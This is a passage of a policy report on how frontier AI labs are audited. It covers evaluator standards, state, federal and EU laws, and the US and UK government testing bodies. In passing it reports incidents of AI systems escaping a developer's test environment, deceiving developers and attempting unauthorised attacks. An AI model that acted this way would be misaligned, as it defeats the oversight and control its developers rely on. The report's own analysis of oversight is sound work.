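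The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors will presumably check. A lab could agree an auditor's fee, staff and access in December, then adopt standards in January that take much more work to audit. It could also write the standards to fit the audit it had already bought. The wording of the auditor's task has also changed. Baker Botts describes an assessment of whether controls work, but the December statement calls for an auditor to "monitor model safety". Monitoring could be a much broader and longer job, which matters to a lab negotiating a contract in the next four weeks.

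Nobody can sue a company merely for breaking a moral commitment, but the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a lab advertised an independent audit that never took place, the agency might have a case. Deception would be much harder to prove if the lab had hired a weak auditor, because the Accord never promised a strong one. Precise criteria would make even a voluntary promise easier to enforce.

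The Standards Authority could supply those criteria, since it plans to accredit auditors. Three of the six companies that signed the Accord would then decide who may audit all six. An independent group of evaluators could write the criteria instead, and several have already started.

### Standards written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The standard is mainly useful in negotiations with labs, because an evaluator who asks for 20 days can cite it and a lab that offers four has to explain why. If the evaluator reports the conditions it worked under, readers can also see when an evaluation fell short of the standard.

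Evaluators can enforce AEF-1 by refusing work that does not meet it. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, a refusal by several could put pressure on a lab. But the lab could hire a company that has not adopted the standard or rely on its own tests, and the evaluators who refused would lose their access. They also face some legal risk if they refuse together. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against defence lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. A shared refusal to work without adequate access is easier to defend than one over fees, but evaluators would be safer if each decided separately.

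The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* come from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They address a different weakness. Two auditors can both report "no serious problems" after doing very different amounts of work, and a level printed on each report would make that difference clear to a reader who knows nothing about auditing.

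The levels measure how much evidence supports a verdict. A high level does not mean that a model is safe, because an auditor could be very confident that a lab met a very weak standard. Labs might still advertise a high level as a safety grade, so each report would need to state its criteria as prominently as its level. AVERI cannot require labs to obtain any level, but insurers, large customers or a regulator could, without writing a technical standard of their own.

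The September letter from more than 200 researchers and evaluators covers what happens inside a lab, and its terms would fix some of the faults in the agreements OpenAI signed two months later. Under the letter's principles, Apollo Research should not need OpenAI's confirmation to publish what staff say, and employees should be able to raise problems without fear of dismissal. The signatories could only try to persuade the labs. Anthropic's terms for METR came closer than OpenAI's to what the signatories asked for, but Anthropic still keeps a veto over SecureBio's review.

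The Federation of American Scientists goes furthest in changing who controls the evaluators. Its clearinghouse would set up accreditation and independent funding, so a lab could no longer use its fee to influence a particular evaluator. The money seems to be available, since even part of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in its partnership with Accenture could support several evaluators if it went through a common pool.

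The clearinghouse would also need the power to assign evaluators, since the researchers in Gujarat believed that pooled payment and independent assignment depended on each other. Where a speciality has too few evaluators for a lottery, it could appoint one itself.

The table shows what each proposal would change and who could enforce it without a new law.

| Proposal | What it would fix | Who could enforce it now |
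|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Too little time, access or independence | Evaluators who refuse unsuitable work |
| AVERI's assurance levels | Verdicts that do not show how far the auditor relied on the lab | Insurers and customers who ask for a level |
| September letter | Labs' control over findings, and retaliation against staff who talk | Labs, by writing the terms into contracts |
| Clearinghouse | Evaluators' dependence on a lab's fee, and unqualified evaluators | The clearinghouse, over evaluators it funds or accredits; labs only if they agree |

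The clearinghouse could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation for careless work, but it could not make a lab admit any evaluator. Government departments could help without new legislation by buying AI only from labs that use accredited evaluators. That would matter less to a lab with few public contracts, and it would not affect models that a lab uses only internally. Amodei acknowledged the limits of voluntary schemes in his November essay, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

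### Capture and the harms left out

Standards written by evaluators can also serve the evaluators' own interests. Existing evaluators might set accreditation requirements that newcomers cannot meet, or favour tests that they already sell. The Center for Democracy and Technology fears capture by AI companies, which could happen to a clearinghouse if labs provided most of its money and could withdraw it each year. Labs would find it harder to punish an unwelcome finding if they committed their contributions several years in advance.

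The Center also warns about harms that nobody assesses. The Accord concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical threats and on AI systems that act without permission. Hassabis's proposal has similar priorities, although it also mentions watermarks on AI-generated images. The Council on Foreign Relations article doubts that the public would trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear, and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. A model could pass every test for weapons and hacking and still reveal personal data or treat job applicants unfairly.

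A single audit of all these harms might examine none of them well. SecureBio's biologists are not the right people to study discrimination in hiring, and a lab might welcome a broad audit that leaves little time for its most serious risks. Separate audits by different specialists would work better, and each report should name the harms it did not examine. Otherwise a company could present a clean result on bioweapons to customers or a court as proof that its model is generally safe.

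## What laws and bills say about auditors and criteria

Legislatures can force a lab to admit an auditor, which neither the planned Standards Authority nor the evaluators can do. As of early December 2026, Illinois was the only American state to have done so for frontier AI, and its first audits are not due until 2028. Legislators also have to decide who picks the auditor, who pays, who writes the criteria and what happens after a bad finding. Most of the laws and bills so far leave several of these choices to the lab.

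### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's *SB 53*, passed in 2025, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the later laws in New York and Illinois. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

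SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so a lab can choose and pay any evaluator, or use none. The lab must report how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, even if none did. It writes its own criteria in its framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the lab breaks them.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act does not require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* found no counterpart to the Illinois audit in New York or California law. New York sets the casualty threshold at 100 people instead of 50, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

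Disclosure lets outsiders hold a lab to its public promises, but only if they find out when it breaks one. If a lab skipped a promised test and left that out of its report, the public would probably learn of it only from an employee. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a step from such self-reporting to independent verification.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

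Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. This requirement applies from January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

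The lab picks the auditor and pays it. The state senate's version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the two from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the lab. The senate's version does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses.

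Auditors get better access than under many of the contracts labs have signed. Under the Senate's version, a lab must show its auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted copies of everything it has published under the Act. The lab can make them read the materials on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. The text does not mention testing the models.

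The criteria are the weakest part. A framework must cover ten subjects, including the abilities that make a model dangerous, precautions against misuse, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The lab sets the thresholds and decides what it will do when a model reaches them. An auditor can fault a lab for omitting a subject or breaking a promise, but has little basis for objecting that its promises are too weak.

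For example, OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model at its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic makes no promise to stop at its comparable level. If both companies kept developing such a model while still working out new safeguards, OpenAI would have broken its framework and Anthropic might not have. Auditors could then report a violation at one lab and full compliance at the other, although both had taken the same risk.

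A lab can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the Illinois law had been in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, the next auditor would have checked the company against the weaker policy. The senate's version fines a lab for breaking its own framework, which gives labs a reason to promise less in them.

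Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has established them for auditing the safety of frontier models. Unless a body such as the Standards Authority sets them by 2028, a lab and its auditor will have considerable freedom to decide how thorough the first audits are.

After a bad audit, the lab must publish the report and a summary within 30 days. The report explains each material deviation and recommends improvements, but the Act does not require the lab to adopt them. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty would be 0.006% of annual revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion a year, so embarrassment is probably the greater deterrent.

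The lab can reduce that embarrassment by redacting the report. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. In the Senate's version, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive only the redacted report. The auditor has no stated right to dispute a redaction in public, a right that METR has under its contract with Anthropic.

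Despite these gaps, the audit would show whether a lab follows its own safety commitments, which OpenAI's four pilots do not show. An auditor with unredacted documents could discover that managers had skipped a required review before a release. In that respect, the Illinois law goes further than most of the agreements signed in 2026.

### California's auditor registry and verification organisations

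Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a lab to hire one. Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Most of METR's current work for Anthropic and OpenAI would probably fall outside this definition, because it examines risks from models rather than legal compliance.

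Registered auditors may not assess their own work or have a business relationship that would be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject while working for the client within the past 12 months. Team members may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but legislators removed that rule, so they can now join the client as soon as the audit ends.

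AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. If the labs' Standards Authority published a standard that became widely used, California law might require auditors to apply it even though no legislator had voted on its content. The law also exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they follow their profession's independence rules, including the AICPA's.

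The audit report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The report must describe each deficiency, suggest remedies where appropriate and disclose any important gaps in the auditor's access. A bad report has no automatic consequences for the lab. The agency can remove an auditor from its register for breaking the rules, but must first give the auditor a chance to correct the problem.

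SB 813, written by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a more exclusive category of auditor called the independent verification organisation. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating these organisations. Applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they will use. A lab that wants an assessment can choose an organisation and pay it market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency can suspend or end a designation, for example over a conflict of interest.

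The June 2026 version of the bill gave the state a larger role than the final law does. It would have created a seven-member commission to write two public standards, one for minimum compliance and one for best practice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI. The others would have been an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, and the attorney general and the head of the accountancy board (or their deputies). The final law has no commission, so the state will approve the verification organisations without writing the standards they apply. The law does require working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, to advise the agency.

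Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies that develop the most powerful systems and whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, Jefferson Public Radio reported. These laws leave both questions open. The group's advice does not bind any lab by itself. California would need a new legal requirement to make embedded evaluators compulsory, because SB 813 explicitly lets companies operate without any audit.

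### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require two kinds of outside review, depending on a developer's size. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party.

A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Each large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with its own framework. As in Illinois, the lab would choose the auditor and could pay it. But the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. This would let the government stop a lab from setting itself an empty standard, although the bill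 leaves the Under Secretary free to demand very little.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also face assessments by licensed verification organisations. These organisations would judge whether a lab's framework and practices are adequate, while the annual audit would cover only whether the lab follows them. Each organisation would propose its own metrics in its licence application, and expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on whether to grant the licence. This resembles the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

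Under the bill, a lab has done enough to reduce catastrophic risk if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's expected benefits are worth $100 billion and that it could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the probability of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails, because the benefits equal the loss but do not outweigh it.

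Evaluators cannot reliably tell a 5% risk of an unprecedented disaster from a 15% one, so two honest organisations could easily reach opposite verdicts. The definition also lets a more useful product carry more risk, even if the people exposed to that risk do not benefit. Congress would choose the principle but leave the hardest part of the judgement to private organisations and one official.

The bill does give those organisations a reason to report problems. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky. The organisation could keep its licence if it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, but the lab had failed to act. This rule resembles the "vigilant incentives" that Bova and colleagues recommend, and like them it works only if the government can discover what the organisation missed.

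After a bad finding, the verification organisation would prescribe corrective action and check that the lab carried it out. According to BillTrack50, which summarises legislation, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model's development or release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is far stronger than any in the state laws. It might even apply to a model that a lab uses only internally, because it covers development as well as release.

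The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If better methods let a small company train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the law would not cover that model until Congress amended it. Ball's warning about fixed thresholds therefore applies to this bill, even though it lets an agency update them.

The FRONTIER Act would also define safety incidents more broadly than Illinois does, to include any loss of control of a model. In the Illinois senate's version, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face might go unreported unless it met another part of the definition, such as the one on deceiving the developer. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, cited that week's news of an AI system breaking out of its developer's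 test environment as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026).

### The European rules and the joint statement

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but does not require an outside evaluator. That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

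Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. The code has two exceptions. A lab can skip the external evaluation if its model is at least about as safe as an earlier one whose risks are already known to be acceptable. It can also skip the evaluation if it looked early enough for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

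The second exception is realistic, because few evaluators are qualified for such work. It also creates a loophole, since a lab that offers poor pay, little access or strict secrecy may get no suitable applicants. The lab chooses the evaluators, sets its own acceptable risk levels and judges whether the model meets them, though it must explain its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this if a lab's answers don't show whether the lab is complying with the Act, or to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including source code. If it finds a problem, it can require the lab to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. It can fine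 a lab up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

Of the six systems in the table, only this one already lets a public authority choose the examiner without the lab's consent. The power applies to investigations of particular cases, so it does not guarantee that every model will be examined. But a lab that hired a lenient evaluator would risk having the Commission's experts repeat the work. The unannounced re-checks in Gujarat had a similar effect.

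Apart from the EU's binding rules, governments have mainly expressed support for independent AI evaluations. In September 2026, nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for them, according to Finland's foreign ministry, as cited by Jefferson Public Radio. The statement creates no auditor or penalty. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic weight to persuade labs to follow such guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubted that an international system could work before the United States had a domestic one.

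The table compares the answers to the five questions.

| Law or bill | Is an outside audit compulsory? | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Who writes the criteria? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Lab, if it wants one | No rule | Lab | Fines if the lab broke its framework |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Lab, if it wants one | No rule | Lab | No consequence tied to an audit |
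| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Lab | Lab | Auditors, drawing on industry standards; the state approves verification organisations | Nothing automatic for the lab |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Lab | Lab | Lab, on subjects the state lists | Redacted report published; fines of up to $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Yes, with a further assessment for the largest labs | Lab, for the yearly audit | Lab, for the yearly audit | Lab and licensed organisations, above a federal minimum | Corrective action; emergency orders if a catastrophe is imminent |
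| EU AI Act and code | Only for signatories of the code, with exceptions | Lab; the Commission for its own evaluations | No rule in the code | Lab, subject to review by the AI Office | Orders to reduce risk or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of turnover |

### Conflicting state rules

Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork" that makes compliance harder. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make the same argument for a single national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by contrast, argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to have created a national standard in practice, because labs offer the same models everywhere.

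So far the three laws differ mainly in how strict they are, and a lab can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a lab that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. A serious conflict would arise if two states required such different audit methods that one audit could not satisfy both. To avoid this, SB 813 requires the state agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable. The Illinois senate's version lets a lab comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

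According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their powers to protect consumers and minors, and their attorneys general could opt in to receive certain reports. If the Commerce Department licensed lenient organisations, a state could read those reports but might be unable to order a better audit. That risk should be taken seriously because the PCAOB's new leaders recently dropped its requirement for an outside reviewer before the rule took effect.

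A federal minimum that states could exceed would reduce the danger, but the labs would lose the uniformity that the sponsors promise. The best argument for overriding state law is that under the federal bill, outsiders would judge whether the largest labs' frameworks are adequate, which no state law provides for. That argument is much weaker if Congress passes the override but removes the licensed organisations to win votes.

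### Legal protection for audited companies

Under the first version of SB 813 that dealt with AI, a company sued over injuries or damage caused by its model could have avoided liability by showing that an approved private body had certified the model. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The final law provides only that an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

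Supporters of legal protection, such as Ball, hope it would persuade labs to accept oversight voluntarily. Without it, SB 813 gives a lab little reason to hire a verification organisation beyond a better reputation and some useful evidence in court. But if a certificate could defeat a billion-dollar lawsuit, a lab would also have much more reason to look for an organisation that grants certificates easily.

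An injured person would find it hard to overcome even a presumption they are allowed to disprove, because most of the evidence is inside the lab. The final wording seems better, since a court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. Stronger protection would still be a mistake while the lab chooses and pays its own auditor. The argument for some protection becomes more reasonable once someone else controls the appointment.

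### What the labs support

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Industry opinion is divided on the state bills. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* noted that the Illinois bill's compulsory audit remained contentious among some industry groups.

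Anthropic published a proposal for a law in June 2026, which the California committee's analysis quotes. Each covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would see an unredacted risk report and the lab's most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review and could criticise the lab's redactions or its conduct during the review. This would give evaluators more freedom to publish than the Illinois senate's version gives auditors. But the evaluator would still review a risk report that the lab wrote, and the lab would have to give only one evaluator full rights. Anthropic already gives METR much the same rights.

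Large labs can afford compulsory audits more easily than small ones, and the Center for Democracy and Technology warns of "regulatory moats". This concern applies less to the FRONTIER Act than to many other schemes, because the bill exempts any developer that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. The bill would more likely benefit the labs by leaving them in control of their frameworks and annual auditors and by protecting them from stricter state laws.

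Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act do not sell AI models. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers the Act's licensing system to detailed technical rules because an organisation can adapt as models change. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, also endorsed the Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". That is a good reason to keep test methods out of a statute, but Congress could still specify who appoints the auditor and who may publish the results, since neither needs to change with each new model.

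### Prospects after the November elections

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed an earlier draft of the federal bill within hours of its release in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Allison Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that the draft's three-year override of state laws on AI development had already brought Trahan significant criticism. The sponsors took the part on frontier models out of the 269-page draft and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act. On 9 September it was still in House committees as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote that month.

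If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress should be more receptive to AI legislation. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get them.

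President Trump opposes binding rules on AI and preferred the voluntary White House Accord. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin expects this to be very hard unless the bill becomes too weak to be useful or another shocking incident changes opinion. He suggests that Congress pass measures both parties already support and negotiate proper funding for CAISSI as part of a bill that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill. He does not expect these workarounds to be enough, and he wants California to take big steps now, until Congress can act.

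## Government testing bodies and the staff who leave them

Wiblin suggests giving CAISSI more money, but this would help only if a government body can test frontier models competently and report what it finds. The American and British bodies have done this work long enough to have track records, which differ sharply.

### CAISSI's agreements, budget and directors

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute's staff test models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that by July 2026 it also worked with Google DeepMind,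 Microsoft and xAI. Its scientists study, for example, whether hostile actors could use a model to develop chemical or biological weapons.

The agreements are voluntary, so a lab that expects a bad result can stop cooperating. But while the labs take part, CAISI can examine unreleased models from five competitors, which few private evaluators can do.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's new tasks include helping companies develop voluntary standards and running unclassified tests for national security risks, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that the centre had also become industry's "primary point of contact" and had to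 guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These jobs can conflict. If the centre published evidence that an American model was dangerous, foreign governments could use it to justify the rules the centre is supposed to resist.

Oduro also complained that officials had often neglected bias and discrimination under President Biden. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter essay from early 2025, argued instead that the Biden administration had defined AI safety so broadly that the subject became partisan. It called for the government to keep the institute and increase its funding, because measuring catastrophic risks is plainly a public job. The essay also reports that on Trump's first day back in office, a government memo suggested that agencies consider dismissing employees on probation, who included nearly everyone at the institute.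 The institute's staff kept their jobs, but a new government body is easy to dismantle when almost all its employees are recent recruits.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), the budget would pay for 33 specialists and leave nothing for computing. METR secured commitments worth seven times as much in six months, and the PCAOB's 2026 budget is 36 times as large. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money.

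Three people led the centre between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, had to leave in less than a week after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, though a department official described the appointment as interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

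One could reasonably object to Burns because a director should not judge a former employer's models. But he could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic and still overseen tests of the other four labs. A government that excludes everyone who has worked at a lab will struggle to find people who know how to test frontier models.

The centre had published technical assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but revealed little about its methods, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. It then stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began to ask why, and AP reports no official explanation. In October, Scale AI published the chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre, so some of the centre's work still reaches the public through its partners.

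### A government standard the public cannot read

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, sets the pass mark in the government's main scheme for testing frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives that power to the director rather than to CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the scheme. A small group of national security officials develops classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and the NSA director decides whether the model meets the definition of a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Industry representatives had opposed a longer period because it would delay products,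 according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. On 4 August officials reviewed a draft with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Participation is voluntary, and the White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

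Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that CAISI has a role in this framework. Because the framework's text is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI's scientists run the tests, advise the NSA or do something else. In July the White House left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although NDTV notes that the list included the Commerce Department.

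Some of the secrecy is sensible, since attackers might learn from published hacking tests. But a government can describe a danger level without revealing the test questions, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their own policies. The government's standard is therefore less open than the labs', and the companies it covers know more about it than the public does. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a White House official says that companies understand what the framework requires, but that doesn't help anyone else judge whether the threshold is too high.

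The Federation's article objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. If the NSA tested a model with a weak harness, for example, the model might score below the threshold and the public would never learn why. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

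These research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so labs could not influence them through fees. But they rely on government contracts, so they would be a better check on the labs than on the government. Adding another assessor would also take time, and a thorough assessment might not fit into 30 days.

The order's tests cover hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never become a covered frontier model. The scheme also begins only shortly before release, like the review Hassabis proposed.

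### White House control over testing

In June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks. Lutnick ended the restrictions after announcing that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. NDTV describes these as national security concerns, while Financial Express links the restrictions to a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. Both may be right, but without a published pass mark, the public could not check whether the models had failed a test or the company had simply fallen out with officials.

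On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

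On 8 November AP reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science and technology advisers to write a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership in the field.

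Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a test result, but outsiders would find it hard to detect such a change as long as the centre publishes no reports.

Informal arrangements also leave less of a record than formal ones. When the SEC changed the PCAOB's leadership and cut its budget, it announced both decisions, so investors could see who was responsible. If a White House adviser asked a CAISI tester in conversation to soften a conclusion, there might be no record to publish or decision to appeal.

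Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the new force, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also serves on it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that these appointments help the administration treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He fears that this approach will overshadow privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn questioned what role government testing plays when labs are also setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outsiders. A public body can at least compare several labs and handle classified evidence, but the public benefits only if people learn something about the results.

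For comparison, AP describes American car safety tests, in which government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison is imperfect because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help an attacker, whereas crash data does not help anyone build a dangerous car. CAISI could still publish which models it tested, how long it tested them and what it concluded.

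MeriTalk reports that Representative Obernolte wants Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. A Commerce Secretary could then not abolish it, but the White House could still direct its staff. To prevent that, Congress would have to add rules, such as a fixed term for the director, a duty to publish and a ban on political instructions about individual results.

### How Washington cut off Britain's testers

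UK AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, judging by AP's comparison. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models. The agency is part of a government department, so British ministers could interfere with it too. Even so, it has published results that are awkward for labs, such as its finding that OpenAI's Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than earlier models.

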